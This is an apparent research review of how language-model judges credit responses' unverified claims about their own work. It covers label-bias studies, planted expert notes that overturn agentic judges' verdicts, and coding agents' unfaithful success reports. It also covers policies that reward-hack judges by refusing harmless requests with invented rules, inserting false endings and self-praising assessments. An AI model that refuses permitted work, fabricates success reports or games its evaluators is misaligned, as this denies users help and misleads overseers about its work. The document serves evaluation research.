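Sun and colleagues didn't plant claims that someone had checked a solution, so their results are only indirect evidence of how judges treat a response's claims about itself. They apply most directly to judges solving the problem independently, which checks the final answer but not the reasons given for it.

Suppose a response gives the correct price for the jacket, $54, and claims that it was confirmed by a second method. A judge that calculates $54 itself may also credit the response for the second calculation, without evidence that it took place. This matters if the score is meant to reward careful work, because a policy could get credit for checks it never made.

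In grading the problem about Henry's trip, R1 gave the student credit for a subtraction that appeared nowhere in the solution, reasoning that the right answer implied it. A judge could use the same reasoning to accept a response's claim that it checked its work whenever the answer is right.

More encouragingly, most of the judges rejected circular solutions, which insisted that their answers were correct and offered almost nothing else. A judge that only repeated a response's assertions would have accepted them, so repetition can't be the whole explanation for judges' failures, at least when the instructions tell them to grade the reasoning strictly. But a solution with almost no reasoning is easier to spot than one unsupported assurance at the end of real working.

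Solving the problem independently is also an imperfect check on the answer itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is checking, its solution will appear to confirm the response's claim. The paper therefore recommends choosing a judge that solves problems differently from that model. It also found logical and mathematical answers easier to check than answers that depend on recalling facts.

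### Do rationales mention what moved the verdict?

Two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, which swapped labels between responses, suggest that a developer who searched a judge's rationales for mentions of self-claims would miss most of the claims' influence. *The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* tested six models.

In the first study, neither judge mentioned a label. When GPT-4o compared explanations of everyday questions, it picked the first response 62% of the time if that response was labeled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time if the labels were swapped. It cited only qualities such as clarity and completeness as reasons.

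The larger study found more varied results, some of which are in the table. The shift is the change in how often the judge picked the first response when the labels were swapped.

| Labels | Task | Judge | Shift, in points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Explanations | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | Explanations | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% |
| New or old | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
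| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Author's ethnicity | Explanations | Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 25% |
| Author's ethnicity | Explanations | Qwen3-235B | 3 | 46% |

Judges were still influenced by labels they mentioned. Gemma mentioned the date in almost half its reasons, yet had a larger shift than GPT-4o, which never mentioned it. Across all the labels, the average shift was 23 points when judges compared stories and 18 points when they compared explanations, but they mentioned the labels in only 2% of their reasons for stories, compared with 10% for explanations.

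The ethnicity results seem to show the reverse, with many mentions of the label and almost no influence on verdicts. That influence may be understated, because both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that change but calculate only the net change. If a label pushed equal numbers of verdicts in opposite directions, the measured shift would be zero. The true share could therefore be larger for any of the labels.

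These judges chose before giving a reason, and a judge that reasons first might mention such labels more often. The labels also appeared outside the responses, and they described author and date more than quality. The results are strong evidence that a judge's explanation can omit an influence on its verdict, but they reveal little about how often chain-of-thought judges omit the influence of a response's claims about itself.

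### Why silence is not evidence of no influence

A self-claim can affect a rationale without appearing in it, by influencing which of the response's strengths and weaknesses the judge discusses. Suppose an essay is well organised but makes one unsupported argument. Without a self-claim, half of the judge's rationales focus on the organisation and end in a score of 8, and half focus on the unsupported argument and end in a 5, for an average of 6.5.

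Now suppose the essay claims that an editor has reviewed it, and this claim leads the judge to focus on the organisation in 80% of its rationales. The average score rises by almost a point, to 7.4, even though every rationale is accurate and none mentions the editor. Only a comparison of many rationales with and without the claim would reveal this shift in focus, and even that would miss any direct effect of the claim on the score.

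The judges' instructions also make them less likely to mention an author's credentials. Marioriyad and colleagues told their judges to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. Credentials don't naturally belong in such an explanation, even if they affected the choice.

### Assertive wording and evidence-first judging

Tapwal and colleagues examined how judges' explanations change along with their verdicts. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and mostly gave them pairs of summaries that were about equally good. In a sample of 100 pairs, two people independently called 94 and 92 ties.

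In the test closest to a response making claims about itself, the researchers rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. They compared three ways of judging, including one that asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, and another, which they call structured chain-of-thought, that told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.

In the evidence-first procedure, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations from the document or the summaries, without giving a verdict. The judge cannot change the notes after this step. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only those notes, and the totals determine the verdict.

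| Procedure | Shift towards the assertive summary, in points | Explanations that echo the assertive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | 4 to 11 | 48% to 67% |
| Structured chain-of-thought | 8 to 14 | 50% to 70% |
| Evidence first | 0 to 2 | 18% to 26% |

Structured chain-of-thought did worst. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency gave the judges more ways to reward a confident tone. But this result is poor evidence against reasoning before a verdict, because the published prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, and the judges may not have written any reasons before choosing.

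Judges using the evidence-first procedure declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases even without any cue, and a tie was usually the right verdict for these pairs. A judge that always declared a tie would also have been unaffected by the assertive tone, so the test can't show whether the procedure still finds the better summary when there is a real difference. Tapwal and colleagues don't report confidence intervals.

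The same study tested labels that identified one summary as a language model's and the other as an older program's. With true labels, Gemma 2 9B gave a plain verdict for the language model's summary in all 1,000 comparisons, up from 540 without labels. With the labels swapped, it still chose that summary 800 times. Simply following the labels should have reversed its preference, so most of the change seems to have come from the presence of labels rather than their content.

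Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels led judges to rewrite their explanations heavily even when the verdict stayed the same. They measured changes of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the explanations before and after would have strongly opposed embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). That's hard to believe of two explanations for the same verdict on the same summaries, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

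### What happens in judges that write no reasons

A direct-scoring judge writes no rationale, so only its scores and activations can be examined. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They added seven types of cue to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Seven judges then scored each answer from 1 to 10, by default without written reasoning.

One cue was a genuine self-claim, a sentence stating that the response had been carefully revised. Xu and colleagues report each cue separately only for Llama 3.1 8B. The self-claim was the only favourable cue that clearly raised this judge's scores, by about 0.8 points on average from a baseline of 5.8. Crediting the answer to a more capable model or adding a scholarly citation had almost no effect, and a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered the score by about half a point.

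This resembles Moon and colleagues' result for code, where a plain statement that the program was correct affected the judges far more than a comment crediting an expert. In both cases, the judges responded more to claims about the work than to claims about its author.

The revision claim raised scores least on grade-school maths, by 0.41 points, and most on graduate-level science questions, by 1.15. This may be because the judge relied more on the claim when it was less able to check the answer. The study doesn't report scores separately for right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the claim led the judge to accept more wrong answers.

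Favourable cues in general raised larger judges' scores less. Averaged over five such cues, the rise was 0.24 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's scores by much more. Xu and colleagues found the same imbalance when the prompt asked for written reasoning, though they don't say how reasoning affected the influence of the revision claim.

To look inside the judges, the researchers compared activations for the same answer with and without a cue. The differences followed a characteristic direction for each type of cue, and became clearer in later layers. They then tested whether moving the activations along that direction changed the score:

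h′ = h + αv

Here h is the judge's activations at one layer, v is the direction associated with the cue, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding v to the activations for an answer without the cue produced scores like those for answers with it. Subtracting v from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to its original level. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, and the direction for a different cue had an effect between the two, so the cues seem to share part of their mechanism.

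This shows that the direction can control the score, but not that it's the only way a cue affects the judge. The researchers tested only three unfavourable cues, so we don't know whether the same method could remove the effect of a claim that the response was carefully revised.

Activations could still help find unreliable scores. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks absent from its training data, it reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

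The classifier detected the cue itself much more easily, with an AUC of about 0.97, and could do so even when the score hadn't changed. A trace of a claim in a judge's activations is therefore no better proof that the claim influenced the score than a mention of it in the rationale.

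## Judges that can compare a claim with a record or run a test

A judge with a test log can see whether a test suite passed, and a judge with the software can rerun the tests. Researchers call a judge with such tools an agentic judge. If judges accept a response's claims about itself mainly because they have nothing to check them against, tools should solve much of the problem.

Tools help judges evaluate agents' work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 516 records of agents doing web research, file and database tasks, and office work. Each model judged them from text alone and then with tools for searching the web or inspecting what the agent had left behind. The tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. A high F1 score means that most of the runs a judge accepts were successful and that it accepts most of the successful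 runs.

A higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean fewer false acceptances. On PowerPoint tasks, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 45 to 76. If half of those runs succeeded, it must have rejected at least 42% of the successful ones when it scored 45, so at least part of the gain came from accepting more successful runs.

Letting the judge take more steps in the environment also helped, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3 without reasoning and 77.1 with it.

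The form of the evidence also matters. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge that could retrieve screenshots agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that inspected the application's final state agreed with them on 113. The judge chose which screenshots to open after reading the agent's reasoning and actions, so a misleading account could lead it to skip the screenshots of the step that went wrong.

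### An expert's note against the judge's own evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* tested whether judges rely on the evidence they gather when someone contradicts it. Four judges graded about 980 agent runs covering databases, files, web research, terminal tasks and software fixes. They had the full record of each run and tools to investigate it, for example by running code or querying the database. They were instructed to investigate before giving a verdict.

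Each judge graded each run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the run three more times with a one-sentence note in its instructions, which falsely claimed that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how many correct verdicts the note overturned and how it changed accuracy. "Harmful notes only" covers the runs that the judge had first graded correctly. "All notes" also includes the runs that it had first graded incorrectly, where the verdict in the note was correct.

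| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy, no note | Accuracy, harmful notes only | Accuracy, all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Overall, the note overturned about a quarter of correct verdicts. Opus went from being the most accurate judge without it to the least accurate with harmful notes. A much weaker remark, from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run, still overturned 8%.

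The rates also varied widely between tasks. The expert's note overturned 36 of Qwen3's 47 correct verdicts on database tasks, but only 10 of Sonnet's 393 on software fixes. Sonnet had produced those software runs, so it may have favoured its own work.

A judge can be right to change its verdict because an expert disagrees, and these judges had no way to detect that the expert was invented. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the judge's. If the judge gave its verdict a 75% chance of being correct before reading the expert's note, that chance should fall to 25%, and the judge should change the verdict. If it started at 99%, the chance should fall only to about 92%, and the judge should keep the verdict.

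One published case is hard to excuse this way. An agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge counted the new rows, checked the required values, compared individual records with the originals, and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it made the same kinds of checks and wrote that the database evidence was clear. It then recounted the records to see whether the expert could be right, and again found all 200. It still failed the run, with 70% confidence, and said it was deferring to the expert.

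### Not looking, misreading and deferring

The judge in the database case saw the contradiction and deferred. A judge with access to evidence can also fail to look at it or misread it, and *Grounded but Not Immune* has examples of both.

In one task, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it built its own 12-row tables and analysed those instead. Without a note claiming that the work met every requirement, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables and gave a score of 95. It noticed that the agent seemed to have used sample data but called this a minor concern.

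In a file-sorting task, the judge confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders. After reading a note saying the agent had failed, the judge decided that the agent had sorted a backup copy instead of the real folder. The judge's check had already shown that this "backup" was the folder it was supposed to grade.

Three people independently classified 97 correct pass-or-fail verdicts that the note had overturned. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to deferring, 18% to investigating too little and 9% to inventing evidence or requirements, the category nearest to misreading. A panel of language models classified a larger set that included other kinds of grading. It attributed 67% of Sonnet's failures and 75% of Opus's to deferring, while the two open-weight judges' failures were more evenly spread. But the panel found invention in 26 of the 97 verdicts, while people found it in only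 9, so the exact split for the open-weight judges is uncertain.

Deferring can also be hard to tell apart from stricter grading. In another example, an answer described a museum's erhu, a Chinese fiddle, as a huqin. The judge accepted the description in two of three gradings, but rejected it in all three with a note that the work was incomplete. Both with and without the note, it found that the erhu belongs to the huqin family. The paper counts this as deferring, but a strict grader could defend the rejection. The note may have changed how much evidence the judge required, as the comment calling code correct seems to have done in Moon and colleagues' experiment.

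In gradings where they took more steps, the two Claude judges abandoned correct verdicts more often, and the open-weight judges did so less often. The paper concludes that telling the Claude judges to investigate more won't fix the problem. But the researchers didn't control the number of steps, so the correlation doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more deferential. A judge that finds a conflict between the note and its evidence may take extra steps to resolve it, as in the database case.

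### From an expert's note to an agent's own claims

The note came from outside the response, and several results suggest that a self-claim would have less effect. One reason is that self-claims nearly always assert success, and on four of the five datasets, notes asserting success did less damage than notes asserting failure. Notes asserting success overturned 12% to 28% of correct rejections, depending on the judge.

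Position also mattered when Sonnet had to list the kinds of error in failed runs. A note claiming that the run contained every kind of error on the list had 77% of its maximum effect when it appeared in the judge's instructions, but 43% when it appeared as a message inside the agent's record. The credibility of the source, mentioned earlier, made a similar difference. A note credited to an expert had 80% of the maximum effect, and one credited to another language-model judge had 38%. These notes claimed failure, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much position or source would change the effect of a claim of success.

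Software fixes were the exception to the pattern for success and failure. Notes asserting success overturned 36% of correct rejections, while notes asserting failure overturned 21% of correct acceptances. The agents in these runs had often produced passing tests and believed that they had succeeded. The paper suggests that this partial evidence may have made someone else's positive note easier to accept, though the judges may also have seen this well-known benchmark in training.

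Even without the note, the records that judges saw included the agents' own accounts, so the experiment can't show how many of the judges' original mistakes those accounts caused. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes a deletion test that would measure this. The test removes the agent's closing message from one version of each record and all of the agent's prose from another. A later paper, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), cites that work for the finding that judges can rely on confident closing language.

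### Agents that report success after a failure

A program that checks the final state of the environment can show whether a judge has credited an agent for a task it didn't complete. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer requests for airlines and shops. At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The paper measures over-crediting by the false acceptance rate.

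The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, received the agent's messages and tool call results, but not the database. With a generic rubric, it accepted 9 of 52 failed runs.

Quinn and colleagues then used known outcomes to improve the rubric, a process they call induction. The judge graded training runs, and a model reviewed the judge's mistakes alongside the true outcomes and rewrote the rubric to prevent them. The researchers repeated this several times and kept the version whose grades best matched the outcomes of a separate set of runs. With this rubric, the judge accepted 6 of the 52 failed runs. When they instead added four graded examples to the generic rubric, the judge did much worse, accepting 17 failed runs.

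The induced rubric reduced over-crediting by one third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as over-crediting "roughly half as often". The reduction rests on three runs, and their significance test gives p = 0.248, so it could easily be chance. On a shopping benchmark, false acceptances fell only from 23 to 22 of 47. With either rubric, the judge accepted just two of the ten successful customer-service runs, so it was poor at telling success from failure in general.

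The three runs show what a better rubric might catch. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge accepted this run with the generic rubric and rejected it with the induced one, though the error message was in the record both times. The output format listed the verdict before the reason, so we can't tell from the reason whether the judge missed the error or saw it and still accepted the agent's claim.

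The most useful criterion in the induced rubric required the agent to complete the request and get the user's explicit confirmation. Without this criterion, false acceptances rose from six to seven.

*Gaming the Judge* reported larger effects. Claims of progress that the screenshots contradicted raised the false acceptance rates of two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, by 20 to 30 percentage points.

### Passing tests that don't prove the claim

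Researchers planted the misleading statements in many of these experiments. Yang and colleagues instead studied reports that coding agents had written for real developers. They compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported.

They then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A second checker, based on the same model, used a list of common kinds of misreporting and had to give a judgment and evidence for each claim it checked. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

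We estimate from these rates that the sample contained about 480 unfaithful claims, of which the plain checker missed roughly 195 and the guided checker roughly 65. Both could read the same records, so missing evidence can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the list from the effect of checking claims individually. Yang and colleagues also warn that the human labels may share some of the guided checker's errors.

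Some of the claims were hard to catch because the agent had run a real check that proved less than the report implied. The clearest examples come from a separate set of 339 claims, nearly all from cases where an agent had admitted a problem after a user challenged it:

- An agent reported that its code was "all clean" after a code checker printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. This line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.
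- A plugin started successfully in a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung when the user tried it.
- An agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the requested update hadn't happened.

A judge that opened the log would find a real check in each case. To catch the problem, it would also have to determine whether the check covered what the agent claimed. Of the 339 claims, 69% overstated in some way what the work had achieved. Far fewer misreported an action or a test result.

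A checker can also demand too much evidence. In one case, the guided checker rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human reviewers accepted the claim, since a successful installation normally creates that file.

### Opening the source behind a citation

A citation is a claim that a source supports a statement, and a judge can test it by reading the source. The judges in Ye and colleagues' experiment with invented book citations could not do this. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts each citation from a research report, fetches the page and checks whether the link works. A language-model judge then decides whether the page is relevant and supports the facts in the sentence that cites it.

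The researchers tested reports by 14 models. For the 11 they class as frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and between 81% and 96% of citations led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% passed the fact check. For GPT-5.4, 94% of citations were relevant and 48% passed the fact check. A judge that only confirmed that the page existed and was on topic would therefore accept nearly twice as many of these citations as one that also checked the facts.

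The fact-check figures may be too low. The judge marked a statement as unsupported if it couldn't find the fact on the page or was uncertain. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check did too, it would have missed any support further down. The system also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the writer may not have meant it to support them all. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the fact check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but don't report its error rate.

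They also varied how many tool calls a model could make during its research. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the models were overloaded with information. Longer passages could also have contributed, because each citation would then cover more sentences.

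Throughout this test, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of citations were relevant, so a working link to a relevant page was weak evidence that a citation supported its claim.

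## What policies learn when they are trained against direct and reasoning judges

If a judge gives a response credit for a false claim while grading a benchmark, one score is wrong. If the judge's scores are a training reward, the same mistake makes the policy more likely to repeat the claim. Training is a harder test than planted text because the policy produces a huge number of responses and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks no researcher thought to plant. Liu and colleagues ran this test with two groups of Qwen3 judges, one trained to reason and the other to score directly.

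### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and treated its scores as correct. It scored about 164,000 responses to a broad mix of user requests. The direct-scoring judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the same scores. The reasoning-trained judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, also copied its reasoning before their reinforcement learning.

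Each judge then supplied the reward for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 new requests. The reward was the judge's expected score, which weights each possible score by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that put 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on an 8 would give a reward of 7.4. A phrase could therefore raise the reward by making an 8 slightly more likely, even if 7 remained the most likely score.

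During training, the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, also scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out requests. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's fall, the policy has learned something that raises only the training judge's scores. This is a form of reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing the task better. If both scores rise, the responses may have improved, or the policy may have learned to get higher scores from both judges without improving its responses.

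### Agreement on a fixed test was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table compares each judge's alpha with the scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting policies late in training.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' late scores from gpt-oss-120b |
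|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, direct, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

The direct 14B judge agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but policies trained against the 14B judge ended up with low scores from the reference judge. Agreement was measured on a fixed test of ordinary responses, and training moves a policy towards responses that the test didn't include.

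On the fixed test, most Qwen3 models agreed with the reference judge more closely before fine-tuning when they reasoned first. The exception was the smallest model, which often skipped its reasoning. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the advantage of reasoning for judges that gave scores. The advantage barely changed for 8B judges that chose between two responses, whose accuracy without and with reasoning was 79.8% and 85.0% before fine-tuning, and 90.0% and 94.8% after.

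### Direct-scoring judges

Most policies trained against direct-scoring judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose to a peak and then fell, and by the end of training all the policies showed severe reward hacking. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14B judge. First, they penalized the policy for moving too far from the original, which failed at all four penalty strengths they tested. Second, they gave the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the reference, as the table shows, but the policies still exploited the judge in much the same way.

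The paper gives no examples of what these policies wrote. We therefore don't know whether they praised themselves or found some other weakness.

### Reasoning-trained judges

Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also eventually received nearly maximum scores from their training judges. This time gpt-oss-120b's scores for them rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. For policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b's scores fell late in training, though less than for policies trained against the 1.7B direct judge.

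The steep rise did not reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, cited invented rules against them, and added an assessment declaring the refusal correct. It also inserted text that made the response appear to have ended, so that the assessment might seem to come from someone else.

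In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The policy refused on the grounds that the platform didn't allow it to write text. It then wrote in its assessment that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives.

The reference judge's rationale for this response treats the invented rules as real and repeats the response's assessment of itself almost word for word. It reports no adversarial content and gives a score of 9, although the judge's instructions were to check whether a response was crafted to win a high score and to treat any such response as very poor. An independent check would also have been easy, because the ban on essays appeared only in the response.

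Liu and colleagues changed the format, content and structure of gpt-oss-120b's prompt and added rules aimed at this specific strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

### Did reasoning help, or did the judges share a weakness?

Liu and colleagues also trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge. These judges wrote reasons before scoring, but policies exploited them much as they had exploited the direct judges, and gpt-oss-120b gave the policies' responses low scores. Policies earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b only when the reasoning judges had also learned from its reasoning.

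The paper takes this as evidence that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning makes the judge more effective. A less favourable explanation is that a judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the copy will fool the original too. The refusals fit this explanation well, at least for the last part of training.

The earlier part of training is more encouraging for reasoning judges. Scores from the reference judge rose slowly for hundreds of steps, without the collapse seen with direct judges. Some of this may have been real improvement, in which case copied reasoning made the judges harder to exploit for a while. But the evidence for that improvement also came from gpt-oss-120b, and the paper doesn't analyse responses from this period separately.

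### The policies also fooled GPT-4.1

Liu and colleagues tested whether the weakness was specific to gpt-oss-120b by checking whether an unrelated judge, GPT-4.1, would reject the refusals. They used Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. GPT-4.1 explains its decision before giving it, so it is a chain-of-thought judge here.

On the 250 creative-writing requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge had a style-adjusted score of 89.6%, where 50% would mean a tie with the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was level with DeepSeek-R1, at 89.2%, and above Gemini 2.5, at 85.2%. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters scored 36.4%.

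The same policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's 500 harder requests, which include mathematics and software engineering. GPT-4.1's instructions for these requests include writing its own answer before comparing the two responses, but its instructions for creative writing do not. The two sets also differ in their requests and baselines, so the lower score does not by itself show the value of solving the task first.

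Another policy did well even when GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer. Liu and colleagues trained it against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses. Its reward for a response was the share of comparisons it won against the policy's other responses to the same request:

reward = number of comparisons won / (number of responses − 1)

This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. Without the style adjustment, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than any other model in the comparison. Its responses contained false endings and repeated self-praise. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that the policy's response met and the baseline's did not.

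In one published example, the policy got around the judge's instruction to solve the task first. A user had asked for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy's response included a script and a new version of the request, which demanded particular headings and the exact code in the response. The judge, GPT-4.1, answered the altered request by reproducing the policy's code, then judged the policy's response to be exactly correct. It marked down the other response for ignoring requirements that the user had never set. As with the sums that Zheng and colleagues' judge copied, the judge appeared to solve the problem independently but took its solution from the response under review.

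GPT-4.1 also described the response as concise, with nothing extra. The response had made almost the same claim about itself, although it ran to several pages and repeated the same material many times. GPT-4.1 could have tested this claim by looking at the response's length.

The response also claimed that the script had been tested on a Mac, but the policy only generated text and had no computer to run it on. The paper doesn't comment on this claim. GPT-4.1's rationale doesn't mention it either, so there is no sign that it affected the verdict.

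The result doesn't hold for the policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which did less well on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the original models.

### Longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of a judge's reasoning mattered by having gpt-oss-120b produce reasoning at three levels of effort and training a Qwen3-8B judge on each.

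| Effort | Average reasoning, in tokens | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Better, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | Highest on average |

Policies reached high training scores sooner against the 43-token judge than against the 200-token one, which suggests that a judge with very short reasoning is easier to exploit. Part of the difference may come from training data, since the 43-token judge was trained on about 125,000 examples and the others on about 165,000.

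The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b scored the responses, not how good they were. Policies trained against the judge with the longest reasoning got the best scores, but gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to refusals with invented rules. More reasoning made the small judge agree more closely with gpt-oss-120b and protected it from tricks that gpt-oss-120b could detect. The experiment gives no reason to think that more reasoning protected the small judge from false self-claims that gpt-oss-120b accepted.

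### How much did the self-assessments matter?

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the self-assessments always appeared alongside other devices, and no version of the responses had only the self-assessment removed. The 89.6% score measures the whole strategy, so we can't say how much of it came from the policy's praise of its own work.

The two published rationales suggest that invented instructions mattered a great deal. In the essay example, gpt-oss-120b first treated an invented rule against the essay as real. Under that rule a refusal was reasonable, so the judge might have given it a high score even without a self-assessment. In the screenshot example, GPT-4.1's reasons are almost all about requirements that the policy had added to the request. The judges' wording resembles the self-assessments in both cases, but this doesn't prove that the self-assessments influenced the judges.

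Researchers could find out by applying the deletion test to saved responses, once to the self-assessment and once to the invented rule. This wouldn't require training another policy.

### Claims of compliance in rubric training

*OPD Before RL*, a rubric-training study from October 2026, comes closer to isolating self-claims. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how to prepare a small model for reinforcement learning, and they compared two methods. In both, a larger model from the same family taught the small one, and only the teacher could see the rubric.

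In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote complete answers and the small model learned to imitate them. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote the answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The researchers then trained both resulting models by reinforcement learning, with rubric rewards from a Qwen3-32B judge.

On a set of science questions, the policy that began by imitating complete answers increasingly described its answers instead of giving them. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the keyword search for claims of compliance flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% of the other policy's. The search also flags harmless remarks about a response's structure or length, so a flag alone doesn't show that the policy was exploiting the judge.

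One question asked for the derivation of a physics formula. The policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. The other policy wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648. The claim about length was evidently false, because the judge could read at most 8,192 tokens, including the question and rubric, and 7,000 English words would normally exceed that limit on their own.

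When the same judge regraded the flagged responses without giving credit for claims alone, the first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other policy's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Since the unflagged responses kept their scores, the first policy's flagged responses must have lost about 0.57 on average, more than half of the maximum reward.

In the regrading, the judge also had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met, which it hadn't done before. Nearly all of the drop, from 0.830 to 0.422, occurred before a separate check of those quotations removed any credit. But the request for quotations may itself have made the judge check more carefully or be stricter about real content. The researchers didn't regrade a sample of unflagged responses, which would have shown how much the new instructions lowered ordinary scores.

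Results on held-out questions were also less stark, with gaps far smaller than the one between 0.404 and 0.889. GPT-4o-mini graded every response to these questions, with similar instructions to ignore unsupported claims. It gave the 7-billion-parameter policies 0.815 after imitation and 0.829 after on-policy distillation, and the 3-billion-parameter policies 0.682 and 0.735. GPT-4o-mini may have been more lenient, or the held-out scores may come from a point in training when the claims were less common.

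#### Did the judge reason first?

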